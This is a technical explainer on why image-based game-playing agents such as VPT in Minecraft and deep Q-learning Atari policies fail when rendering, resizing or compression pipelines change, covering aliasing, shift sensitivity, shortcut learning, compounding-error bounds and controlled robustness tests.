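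The manual's warning is good evidence that the problem is real, since people who build these agents met it often enough to write it down, but it is weak evidence of how large the problem is. There appears to be no published experiment that runs VPT with two resizing methods and compares the results, so we don't know whether the wrong method makes the agent collect slightly fewer diamonds or leaves it unable to make a pickaxe. The classifier results don't answer this question either, because those networks sorted single photographs and never had to act on a sequence of frames.

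Jucys and colleagues report that one episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so running 1,000 episodes with each method would take only about 500 hours. Diamond pickaxes are too rare to be a good measure, as 1,000 episodes would produce only about 20. Iron pickaxes are a better measure because the success rate is about 80%, and 1,000 episodes with each method should be enough to detect a fall of around five percentage points.

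Without such a test, a developer whose copy of VPT plays badly can't tell from low scores alone whether the fault is in the input frames or in the network's arithmetic. In the notes released with the code, Baker and colleagues specify a version of PyTorch and warn that a newer one might subtly change the agent's behaviour, leaving it mostly sensible but short of its reported performance. That fault would be in the arithmetic, even with every input pixel correct. Comparing the arrays at the network's input can distinguish the two causes.

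### Later agents and larger frames

Some later Minecraft agents kept VPT's input size. One agent's configuration file on Hugging Face specifies images of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels. It also lists 160 by 256 for MineCLIP, a separate network that relates Minecraft video to text, so a program running both the agent and MineCLIP may have to resize the same frame to two different sizes.

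Others use more pixels, so the choice of resizing method matters less. The example in CraftJarvis' documentation shrinks the frame to 224 by 224. At that size, OpenCV's bilinear method reads every row and skips 30% of the columns, compared with 80% at 128 by 128. A thin vertical line can still disappear, but in fewer positions.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that avoids the shrink to 128 by 128 by taking frames at 640 by 360, the size of the contractors' recordings. It learned from 2,541 hours of those recordings and practises inside a world model, a network that has learned to predict how the game's video will continue. Dreamer 4 must still compress each frame, but a trained part of the network does this. The compression is therefore part of the agent's weights, and a developer can't replace it by accident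 when changing image libraries.

The agent learned only from recordings and never practised in the real game. In tests of 1,000 hour-long episodes, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. A version of VPT that had also learned only from video got no further than sticks, which it made in 53% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues changed the network, the training method and the data as well as the frame size, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra pixels contributed.

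Keeping the full 640 by 360 frame removes only the final shrink to 128 by 128. The contractors' recordings still came from a larger window, used the darker brightness setting, and went through video compression. Dreamer 4 learned from these recordings, so a live game rendered directly at 640 by 360 would still give it slightly different pixels.

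## Why a network reacts to differences that people do not see

A neural network multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, and repeats this over many layers until it has a score for each action. Thousands of pixel changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a very different score or cancel out, depending on how well they match the pattern of the weights.

### How small changes add up

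A hypothetical single-layer policy multiplies each of the 49,152 numbers in a Minecraft frame, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the products. Half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01. The total is the log-odds of attacking, so a total of 0 means a 50% chance.

Now change every input by 1/255, which is one level on the usual colour scale. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by

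49,152 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.93

and the chance of attacking goes from 50% to 87%. If the signs are random, most of the products cancel, and the typical change in the score is

√49,152 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.009

which moves the chance by about 0.2 percentage points. Raising every input by one level does even less, because the positive and negative weights cancel exactly. Yet all three altered frames are equally far from the original, whether one measures the L∞ or the L2 distance.

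Changing the resizing method changes pixels along lines, edges and speckle but leaves flat areas alone, so the difference depends on the picture, unlike random noise. For example, OpenCV's bilinear method draws the white vertical line at 255, and area averaging draws it at 51. If the line runs the full height of the frame, switching from bilinear to area averaging lowers 384 inputs by 0.8 each and leaves more than 99% of the frame unchanged. With random weights along that column, the score typically moves by about 0.16. But a policy that uses vertical lines to find trunks probably has weights of one sign along the column, in which case the score moves by 3.07.

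The size of a pixel difference therefore sets an upper limit on the harm but does not predict it. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves such a limit for a fixed policy. To calculate it, add up the sizes of the observation changes over the episode, giving later steps less weight, and multiply the sum by constants for how steeply the network and the reward can respond. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1.93 on the single-layer score for all three patterns, including the one that has no effect.

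### Fine texture and edges

A change of pipeline is more likely to affect a network that relies on the details pipelines alter. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, mostly classified the cat as an elephant, while people mostly recognized it as a cat.

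Later work disputes what this means. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) adapted the test to resemble those psychologists give children, and the networks then preferred shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour cues instead of setting them against each other. It found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods and designs substantially reduce this reliance.

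Whether networks rely on texture or local shape matters less for rendering than one might expect, because a different resizing routine changes both the texture and the short stretches of outline that make up local shape. A network that recognised a tree by its overall outline would be less vulnerable to such changes. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a reassessment of 52 networks. Some newer ones had moved in that direction, but even these were still substantially more texture-biased than people.

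All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and it may not carry over to games. Burgert and colleagues found that networks rely more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite and aerial images. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) tested agents that act in a simulated scene, altering either the textures or the shapes of objects, with the same limit on the size of the change. The agents' accuracy was 4% with altered textures and 27% with altered shapes. People showed the reverse pattern, classifying 83% of the texture-altered objects correctly and 33% of the shape-altered ones. But the experimenters had searched for the most damaging alterations, so we can't infer from the result what an ordinary change of renderer would do. The saliency maps that link VPT's search for trees to foliage also suggest that agents rely on texture, though that method has weaknesses.

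Compression is a more ordinary example, though again not from policies. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) varied the JPEG quality of test images for models that answer questions about pictures. People can barely notice differences in quality above 70, but these differences affected the ranking of models with similar scores.

### Shifts of a pixel or less

Changing the resizing rule can also shift the picture slightly. In Minecraft, for the same output column, the half-pixel rule and the simpler rule x = n · r sample input columns two pixels apart, a shift of 0.4 pixels in the 128 by 128 frame. A convolutional network might seem immune to this shift because it applies the same filter at every position, so the filter's responses move with the picture.

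Most networks then discard some of those responses to save computation. With a stride of 2, a layer keeps only every second position. This downsampling causes aliasing, just as it does in an image. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates the problem with max-pooling, a common operation that keeps the largest value in each small window. If the row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger value of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts one place to the left and becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which no longer contains the stripes.

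Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often small shifts and changes in size alter a classifier's answer. They tested each of six networks on 1,000 photographs. When they cropped the photographs as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the answer changed for roughly 5% to 14% of them, depending on the network. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the figure reached almost 30%. Enlarging the small picture from 100 to 101 pixels also changed many answers.

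To test whether strides were responsible, Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without them on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Its answers did not change when the picture moved, even at picture sizes it had not been trained on, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with strides. So strides cause the sensitivity, at least in that network. Removing strides takes too much computation for large images.

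A remedy that needs less computation is to blur each layer's responses before discarding any, as a good resizing routine does with pixels. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this anti-aliasing and found that it helped only partly. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the networks' answers when the pictures were smaller than those in training.

Blurring does not fix everything because the layers also contain thresholds. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright point, blurred and then sampled at every second position, gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the point starts one place further left, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows sum to 8, so a later layer that adds up the responses would get the same answer. But if a threshold first sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

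Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, first cut the image into square patches, and the patch edges create a similar problem. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a separate source of aliasing and averages a model's predictions over several grid positions. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) write in *Alias-Free ViT* that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. Their redesigned version resists shifts better than other models of similar size.

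*Impoola* (2025) provides the most direct measurement for policies, comparing two networks on the Procgen games. Impala, a widely used design, has separate weights for each position in its last set of responses, so a shifted object is processed with different weights. Impoola first averages the responses over all positions. In the game Bigfish, moving the characters by a few pixels changed Impala's action probabilities considerably and Impoola's much less. Both networks had trained on the same levels, so the difference came from their design. However, the background stayed still while the characters moved, so the test partly changed the game's state. It shows that policies can be sensitive to position, but is weaker evidence of how they respond when the whole frame shifts.

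*MDP Playground* (2019), which tested reinforcement learning agents on simple tasks, also found that image shifts were harder for the agents than any other image transform it applied. This was unexpected because the agents used convolutional networks.

### Artefacts that predict the right action

Even a network that ignored small shifts could rely on something that only one renderer produces. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they call observational overfitting, in which a policy learns from image features that happen to correlate with reward but have no bearing on how the game works.

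Song and colleagues use the example of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward for moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, because the numbers there rise as the agent progresses. An agent that received only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward of 5,000 on the training levels. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The experiment does show that policies learn such shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they learn from resizing artefacts, because the scoreboard is part of the game's display and the test changed the levels.

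A small calculation shows how an artefact could enter a policy. Suppose the correct action is to turn by an amount s, the tree's distance from the centre of the screen. The frame supplies two numbers, o₁ from the trunk and o₂ from an aliasing pattern in the leaves. With the training pipeline both always equal s. Then the policy

turn = α · o₁ + (1 − α) · o₂

is perfect for every value of α. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its input. Here the inputs are identical, so weights that both start at zero grow together and end at ½ each. If a new pipeline removes the aliasing pattern, o₂ becomes 0 and the agent turns only half as far as it should.

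Song and colleagues analyse the same situation with larger matrices. Part of each observation encodes the state in the same way on every level, while the rest encodes it differently on each. With only one training level, many policies perform equally well, and most of them depend on the part that changes between levels. For a one-step version of the task, they prove that gradient descent from a random start can't remove this dependence. In longer tasks, the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. A policy trained with one rendering pipeline is in the same position as an agent trained on one level.

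Training can make an agent more likely to rely on such shortcuts. In *Bad Habits* (2023), Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek describe a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. Once an agent always takes the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, it can infer the correct goal from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. When the experimenters added ice that pushed agents onto the other path, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. The ice changed the maze's dynamics rather than its appearance, but a Minecraft agent that always approaches trees in the same way could plausibly come to depend on the pixel pattern that this approach produces.

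The dependence can take two forms, which Hüyük and colleagues distinguish by splitting a policy into a part that summarises the frame and a part that chooses the action. The summary may include both the tree and the exact speckle of its leaves, so that the part that chooses the action treats a familiar tree with new speckle as unfamiliar. Retraining that part could then be enough. Or the summary may include only the speckle and leave out the tree, in which case the policy needs a new summary.

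### Why training with one pipeline leaves these weaknesses in place

Behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning both train a policy only on the training pipeline's frames, f(s). Two policies that agree on every f(s) do equally well in training, even if one also works on another pipeline's frames, f′(s), and the other fails completely on them.

This applies to each of the weaknesses above. The usual speckle of leaves identifies a tree as well as the outline of its trunk does, and training does not penalise a policy for using an artefact that always accompanies the right action. Shifts are a partial exception, because a moving camera supplies many slightly different views of the same tree. But every view passes through the same sampling grid, and training never requires the policy to respond in the same way to two renderings of one state.

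### The comparison with adversarial perturbations

An attacker who can read a network's weights can produce the worst case on purpose. In the single-layer example, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every other input, which gives the full 1.93. For a deep network, the attacker computes the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, and shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the error.

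Adversarial perturbations show that some small changes to an ordinary frame can harm a policy's performance. An ordinary pipeline change, such as switching resizing libraries, may not have the same effect, because the library has no access to the policy's weights and its pixel differences weren't chosen to cause harm.

Some evidence suggests that harmful directions are common enough to hit by accident. Azulay and Weiss did not use a search to choose their one-pixel shifts. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies for five Atari games against an attack found by search and against simpler changes, including blur, compression and a shift of one or two pixels. The simpler changes often lowered scores about as much as the attack did. In all five games, the shifted frames were also closer to the originals than the attacked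 frames were, as measured by LPIPS, the similarity score based on a trained network.

Those results need some care. The amount of shift, blur and rotation differs from game to game, so the settings were apparently chosen for each game, which is a mild form of search. Not all the changes were subtle, either. For the game Riverraid, the brightness change multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which would turn every pixel below about 115 black, and a person would surely notice that whatever its LPIPS score.

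A harmful direction also tends to push a policy the same way in many situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) found that in three Atari games, moving frames along one sensitive direction mainly switched the policy from one particular action to another. If a resizing difference had a component along such a direction, it could cause the same mistake repeatedly, because the pipeline alters every frame in the same way.

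The sensitive directions depend on the pipeline. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) computed the main sensitive direction for different sets of frames and scored how closely each matched that of the original frames, from 0 to 1. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, a second run with unaltered frames scored 0.99, a searched attack 0.95, compression 0.91 and blur 0.27. Part of the drop under blur may occur because the policy plays differently and so reaches different states. In the 2023 experiments, training policies to resist searched attacks made them more vulnerable to several of the simpler changes, so resistance to such attacks is a poor guide to how a policy will perform with a new renderer.

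### Missing training data or network design?

A competing view holds that the network's design matters little. On this view, the network fails on unfamiliar images because it was not trained on them, and a large and varied enough training set would fix the problem.

Azulay and Weiss found strong support for part of this when they scored each test photograph by its similarity to the closest training photographs. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The pattern was almost the same in three different networks. It also appeared in networks with anti-aliasing, where the answer changed in up to 20% of cases for unusual photographs. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that data augmentation during training affected how much networks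 relied on texture, whereas replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism transformers use, made no substantial difference.

But very large training sets have not removed shift sensitivity. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compared OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion images, and DINOv2, also trained at large scale, with AFC, a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing. Each test moved the crop by one pixel, as a slight turn of a camera would. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of pictures for which no such shift changed the result. In the last column, the result is the most similar picture that the network finds among 1,300 of the same class.

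| Network | Accuracy | Same label | Same most similar picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 76.7% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 89.8% |

OpenCLIP kept the same label no more often than an ordinary ResNet-50. AFC was the steadiest by a wide margin, although DINOv2 was more accurate. These networks differ in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of data. The network without strides is clearer evidence because it stayed steady at picture sizes that were not used in its training.

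Network design affects policies too. Song and colleagues trained a range of networks on the same 100 levels of CoinRun. All scored 9 or 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. The new levels also had new layouts, so the differences in score do not only reflect how the networks handled changes in appearance.

On balance, the network's design explains much of its sensitivity to shifts, while missing training data better explains its reliance on a renderer's artefacts. If the trunk and the aliasing pattern always appear together, no network can learn from those frames alone which of them will remain when the software changes. Frames from a second pipeline would show the trunk without that pattern, which is the reasoning behind data augmentation.

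Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about network design in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*. They modified Procgen to draw the same games at sizes from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels, trained Impala and Impoola agents at each size, and tested them on unseen levels. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, Impoola's best score was 0.674, at 112 by 112, and Impala's was 0.527, at 80 by 80, which is the 28% advantage the paper reports. Larger frames helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as the space shooter Starpilot.

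Each agent played at the frame size it had trained with, so the study measures how well agents handle new levels, not how they react to changed rendering. It does show that small frames discard details that a policy can use. In Starpilot, as the frames grew, Impoola's policy became sensitive to a smaller share of the picture, responding more to ships and projectiles and less to the background. A policy like that might depend less on a renderer's artefacts, but nobody has shown that it does. The modified games would make this fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could draw each frame at 112 by 112, shrink it to 64 by 64 with two different methods, train Impala and Impoola on one version, and test both on the other.

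## How slightly different actions become failed episodes

Unlike an image classifier's answer, a policy's action affects its next input, because it changes the state of the game. If a different renderer makes the Minecraft agent turn slightly too far, the tree is off-centre in the next frame. If the agent then walks past the trunk, it may end up pressed against leaves, with a view that hardly any player in the training videos had. That view is unfamiliar because of both the renderer and the agent's position, so another mistake is more likely.

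Baker and colleagues saw this kind of loop without changing the renderer. People playing Minecraft do nothing on 35% of steps, but early versions of the cloned policy often did nothing on more than 95%. This is probably because people pause for many steps at a time, so when the picture is still in the recordings, the player usually keeps pausing. Once the policy pauses, the picture stays still, so it pauses again. Removing pauses from the training data generally made the agent craft items more often.

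Small differences also matter when a task needs many correct actions in a row, even if every frame is otherwise familiar. In the earlier example, the agent attacks a tree with probability 0.99 given the old frames and 0.90 given the new ones. Suppose it draws each action independently and must start the log again after any interruption. With the old frames, it then needs 83 actions on average to get sixty attacks in a row, which takes about four seconds. With the new frames, it needs about 5,560 actions, which takes more than four and a half minutes.

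### How error grows with the length of an episode

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty for a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length. In the standard version, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, an episode lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

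Until its first mistake, the clone acts exactly as the expert would. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the clone's error rate at that step. After a mistake the clone may be in states the expert never visits, where ε gives no information, so the proof assumes the full cost of 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left:

extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = T²ε

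In an episode that is twice as long, the policy has twice as many chances to make a first mistake, and it can lose about twice as much reward after making one.

Errors do compound this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program errs once in 1,000 times when the previous item is correct, his formula gives about 284 expected mistakes over 1,000 items when it has to use its own predictions, compared with one when it is always given the correct previous item.

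The proof doesn't require the expert to be a person, so the expert can be the policy with its original frames, π_f, and the clone can be the same policy with new frames, π_f′. ε is then how often the two renderings lead to different actions, and the performance gap is at most T²ε if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a policy that samples its actions, ε becomes the average total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of actions.

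*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate, because an episode can lose at most T. With 24,000 steps, the two are equal when ε is 1 in 24,000. Above that rate, the bound doesn't rule out a total collapse, though one may not happen.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for a given number of recordings, the reward a cloned policy loses relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to T, rather than T². The result applies when cloning minimises −log π(a|o), as VPT's did, the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and a single network used for all steps can represent the expert. Longer recordings help because they offer more chances to detect a policy that departs from the expert. But recordings from one renderer can't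 reveal departures that happen only on another renderer's frames, so this guarantee doesn't carry over to an observation shift.

### An episode of 24,000 actions

A skilled Minecraft player needs about 24,000 actions to make diamond tools. If each action has an independent chance p of a mistake that ruins the attempt, the chance of success is (1 − p)²⁴⁰⁰⁰. The table compares this with shorter tasks, using the action counts Baker and colleagues give.

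| Goal | Actions | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 60 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% |
| Crafting table | 970 | 99% | 91% | 38% |
| Stone tools | 2,790 | 97% | 76% | 6% |
| Diamond tools | 24,000 | 79% | 9% | 1 in 27 billion |

With p at 0.001, a developer who checked a new renderer by watching the agent chop down a tree would probably see nothing wrong.

Real mistakes are not independent, and some parts of the task are much harder than others. In *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020) trained agents to imitate human play on a sequence of 11 subtasks that ends with making an iron pickaxe. Failing one subtask blocks all the later ones. Their best agent made a stone pickaxe in 82% of episodes but an iron one in about 1%. Typical failures included getting stuck in a region without trees and being underground without enough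 resources to finish.

### What the ability to recover changes

Few mistakes in Minecraft are final. Even death doesn't end an episode in VPT's environment. The agent drops everything it carries and respawns near its original position.

Suppose p is 0.001, but each mistake wastes only 60 actions. An attempt to make diamond tools then includes about 24 mistakes, which add 1,440 actions, or 72 seconds. If one mistake in a hundred is fatal, the chance of success is about 79%, compared with 1 in 27 billion when every mistake is fatal.

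Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε for this situation, where u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

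In this bound, ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches, including those after its mistakes. A policy that has only copied good play may do badly after a mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, in which the policy plays, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes this as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

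Reinforcement learning provides some of the same experience, because the policy plays during training and has to deal with its own mistakes. That experience can narrow again as the agent settles into one way of playing, as it did in the maze Suau and colleagues built. With either method, the policy practises recovering only on frames from the training renderer. After the renderer changes, it must recover using the same kind of frame that caused the mistake.

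For a robot with continuous movements, almost every action is slightly off, so the question is whether these deviations shrink or grow. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* uses a factor ν that limits how much the distance between two runs can grow in one step. The paper applies it to a change in physics, but the same algebra works for a renderer that pushes the robot off course by up to ζ per step. After t steps the distance is at most

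ζ · (1 + ν + ν² + … + νᵗ⁻¹)

If ν is 0.99, this never exceeds 100ζ. If ν is 1.01, it reaches about two million ζ after 1,000 steps.

Cloned robot policies often fail to recover from errors even in experiments not designed to test rendering. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain behavior cloning with one action predicted at a time succeeded in an average of 0.5% of live runs across 51 manipulation tasks. The best of five modified versions reached 9.8%. The paper links these low rates to compounding errors.

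### Bounds on the performance gap

Mahajan and Zhang bound the gap for a policy that expects renderer setting θ, such as a camera angle, but receives frames made with setting θ′. In simplified notation:

gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · [ |Ā| + 2γ · A_max · D / (1 − γ) ]

D = L_f · L_φ · L_π · d(θ, θ′)

- γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

- Ā is the average advantage of the actions chosen from the new frames, in the states that the policy visits with the old ones. An action's advantage is the return it brings beyond what the policy expects on average in that state.

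- A_max is the largest size that this average reaches in any single state.

- d(θ, θ′) is the distance between the two settings.

- L_f, L_φ and L_π are Lipschitz constants, meaning limits on how steeply one thing can change with another. They apply to the frame as the setting changes, the network's internal summary as the frame changes, and the action probabilities as the summary changes. Their product with the distance, D, limits how far the action probabilities can move in any state.

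Mahajan and Zhang print the first term without the absolute value, but the bound doesn't hold without it. If γ were 0 and the new actions were worse, their right-hand side would be negative.

Two resizing routines don't differ by a setting such as an angle, so d has no obvious value for them. A later theorem in the same paper avoids this problem by using the largest difference between the network's summaries of the same state under the two pipelines. A developer can estimate this difference by running both versions of many frames through the network, though a sample may miss the frame where it is largest.

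The bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.99, the value in Mahajan and Zhang's experiments, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. If each reward is at most 1, no return can exceed 100, so with A_max = 1 the bound guarantees nothing once D exceeds about half a percentage point. The Lipschitz constants loosen the bounds further because they describe the steepest response to any frame, including frames the agent will never see. Mahajan and Zhang measured returns at different camera angles but did not test how close the bound was to the actual gap.

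*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* also has a version of its bound that uses the network's summaries instead of the pixel changes, and it looks much tighter:

gap ≤ L_r · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

Here ϱ is the largest difference between the two summaries of one state, L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the action, and the steps run from 0 to T. With γ = 0.99, the last factor is at most 100. But the proof compares the two renderings along the same sequence of states, so it leaves out the feedback loop. The paper's wider analysis also assumes that small changes in state or action have small effects, which the paper acknowledges may not hold. In Minecraft, for example, a single step can take the agent from solid ground into lava.

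The difference between summaries is still informative. The same paper changed colours or backgrounds and averaged the resulting difference over runs of 1,000 steps for each of six training methods. The method known to cope worst with such changes generally had the largest differences, and the strongest methods had small differences on most tasks.

### Memory and the choice of action

Many game-playing policies receive a stack of recent frames, often four, so that they can detect motion. With a stack of four, one odd frame affects four decisions. If the whole pipeline changes, every frame in the stack is odd, and the differences between frames change too. For example, a policy that learned to detect turning from the flicker of thin lines could misjudge the turn when frames are resized by area averaging.

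VPT's memory goes further back, and the environment doesn't clear it when the agent dies. Memory might help with a single bad frame, because the frames around it are normal. It can't help this way when every frame has the same fault, and it also retains the results of the agent's own odd behaviour.

Some robot policies use action chunking, which means choosing several actions from one observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that error in ordinary behavioral cloning can grow as fast as 2ᴴ over H steps, while choosing k actions at a time can limit the growth to about (k + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ. For 100 steps and chunks of ten, the limit falls from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁰. A policy that chooses each action from an older state gets the same benefit. The result requires the policy to predict the expert well over the whole chunk, and a mismatched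 frame could spoil all k actions.

The effect of a new renderer also depends on how the agent uses its probabilities to choose an action. It can sample from them or always take the most likely action. In the tree example, an agent that always takes the most likely action attacks every time, since the probability of attacking is above one half with either renderer (0.99 and 0.90). It therefore gets the log in three seconds with both.

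When two actions are nearly tied, a small rendering change can affect an agent that always takes the likeliest action more than one that samples. If a new renderer lowers the chance of attacking from 0.51 to 0.49 and the only alternative is to wait, a sampling agent changes about one choice in fifty. An agent that always takes the likeliest action now waits every time it would have attacked. If waiting leaves the frame unchanged and this agent has no memory, it will wait forever, whereas a sampling agent will soon attack.

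Amiranashvili and colleagues found that sampling actions mattered a great deal for their Minecraft agent. The agent earned a higher return than a policy trained with a different loss when it sampled, but a lower return when it always took the most likely action. They didn't vary the renderer, so the experiment doesn't show which method works better on frames rendered differently.

### Why accuracy on recorded frames can look normal

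An offline test runs the policy on recorded frames and counts how often its action matches the player's. If the recordings went through the training pipeline, the test can't detect a fault in the live pipeline. Passing them through the live pipeline would expose changed actions, but not their consequences, because each recorded frame follows from the player's actions, whatever the policy chose.

The average can also hide rare mistakes that matter. Over 10,000 recorded frames, a policy with a fatal error rate of 0.00001 would make 0.1 fatal errors on average, and one with a rate of 0.0001 would make one. Few offline tests would distinguish the two policies, yet the first has a 79% chance of making diamond tools and the second has a 9% chance. Players also disagree about what to do, so even a good policy's action often differs from the recorded one.

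Amiranashvili and colleagues found that offline scores can be a poor guide to how well a policy plays. As training continued, their policy's prediction error on unseen human recordings rose, which would normally indicate overfitting, but its return in the live game kept improving. Separate training runs had almost identical errors, but their returns fluctuated. Baker and colleagues also report that prediction error was not consistently related to results in the game, which often slowed their progress.

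Work on robots has found similar mismatches. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small changes in a cloned policy's training error can cause disproportionately large changes in its live performance. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose motors pull each joint towards a target position. Its upper bound on the chance of failure depends on the prediction error multiplied by how strongly the control loop amplifies mistakes, so a set-up with lower prediction error may fail more often if its control loop amplifies mistakes more.

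Amiranashvili and colleagues trained without access to the game but needed it for evaluation. They saved eight versions of the network during each training run and scored each version by its average reward over 100 live episodes.

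## What controlled tests of changed rendering have found

The most direct way to measure how a new renderer affects a trained policy is to have it play the same live game with its usual frames and then with altered ones. Researchers have done this with alterations ranging from a one-pixel shift to a change of every colour on the screen. Many cut the score to the level of random play, but some did no harm.

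### Slight shifts, rotation, blur and compression

Korkmaz tested deep Q-learning policies on five Atari games. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to estimate the return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Each test altered every frame before it reached the policy but did not change the game itself. The table gives average scores over ten runs. The searched attack is an adversarial perturbation.

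| Game | Original frames | Searched attack | Shift | Rotation | Blur | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | about 850 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| James Bond | about 520 | 285 | 70 | 190 | 190 | 60 |
| Pong | about 20 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −19.4 |
| River Raid | about 15,200 | 1,168 | 988 | 873 | 820 | 2,589 |
| Time Pilot | about 9,400 | 4,090 | 3,560 | 3,150 | 3,880 | 3,980 |

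Korkmaz reports each loss as a fraction of the largest possible loss, and the approximate scores on original frames are derived from those fractions. The shift was one pixel along one axis in James Bond and at most two pixels along each axis in the other games.

Random play scores about 14 in Bank Heist, −21 in Pong and 1,340 in River Raid, according to baselines reproduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025). So the policies did no better than random play on shifted frames in those three games. The shift was just as damaging in Time Pilot. The policy kept more than a third of its score there, but random play alone earns about 3,570 points.

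The shift produced a lower average score than the searched attack in all five games, but the difference is clear only in James Bond. In Pong both scores are at or near the minimum, and in the other three games the margins of error overlap. The attack looks for the smallest change that makes the policy abandon its preferred action, not for the replacement action that would lower the score most, so it wasn't the most damaging attack possible. The experiment therefore shows that a crude shift can do as much damage as this attack, but not that it can do as much as the worst possible one.

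Some of the changes are easier to see than others. Atari agents usually receive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The 1.4-degree rotation used for Bank Heist moves the edges of such a frame by about one pixel. The 5-degree rotation used for Time Pilot moves them by nearly four pixels, a tilt that a person would probably notice.

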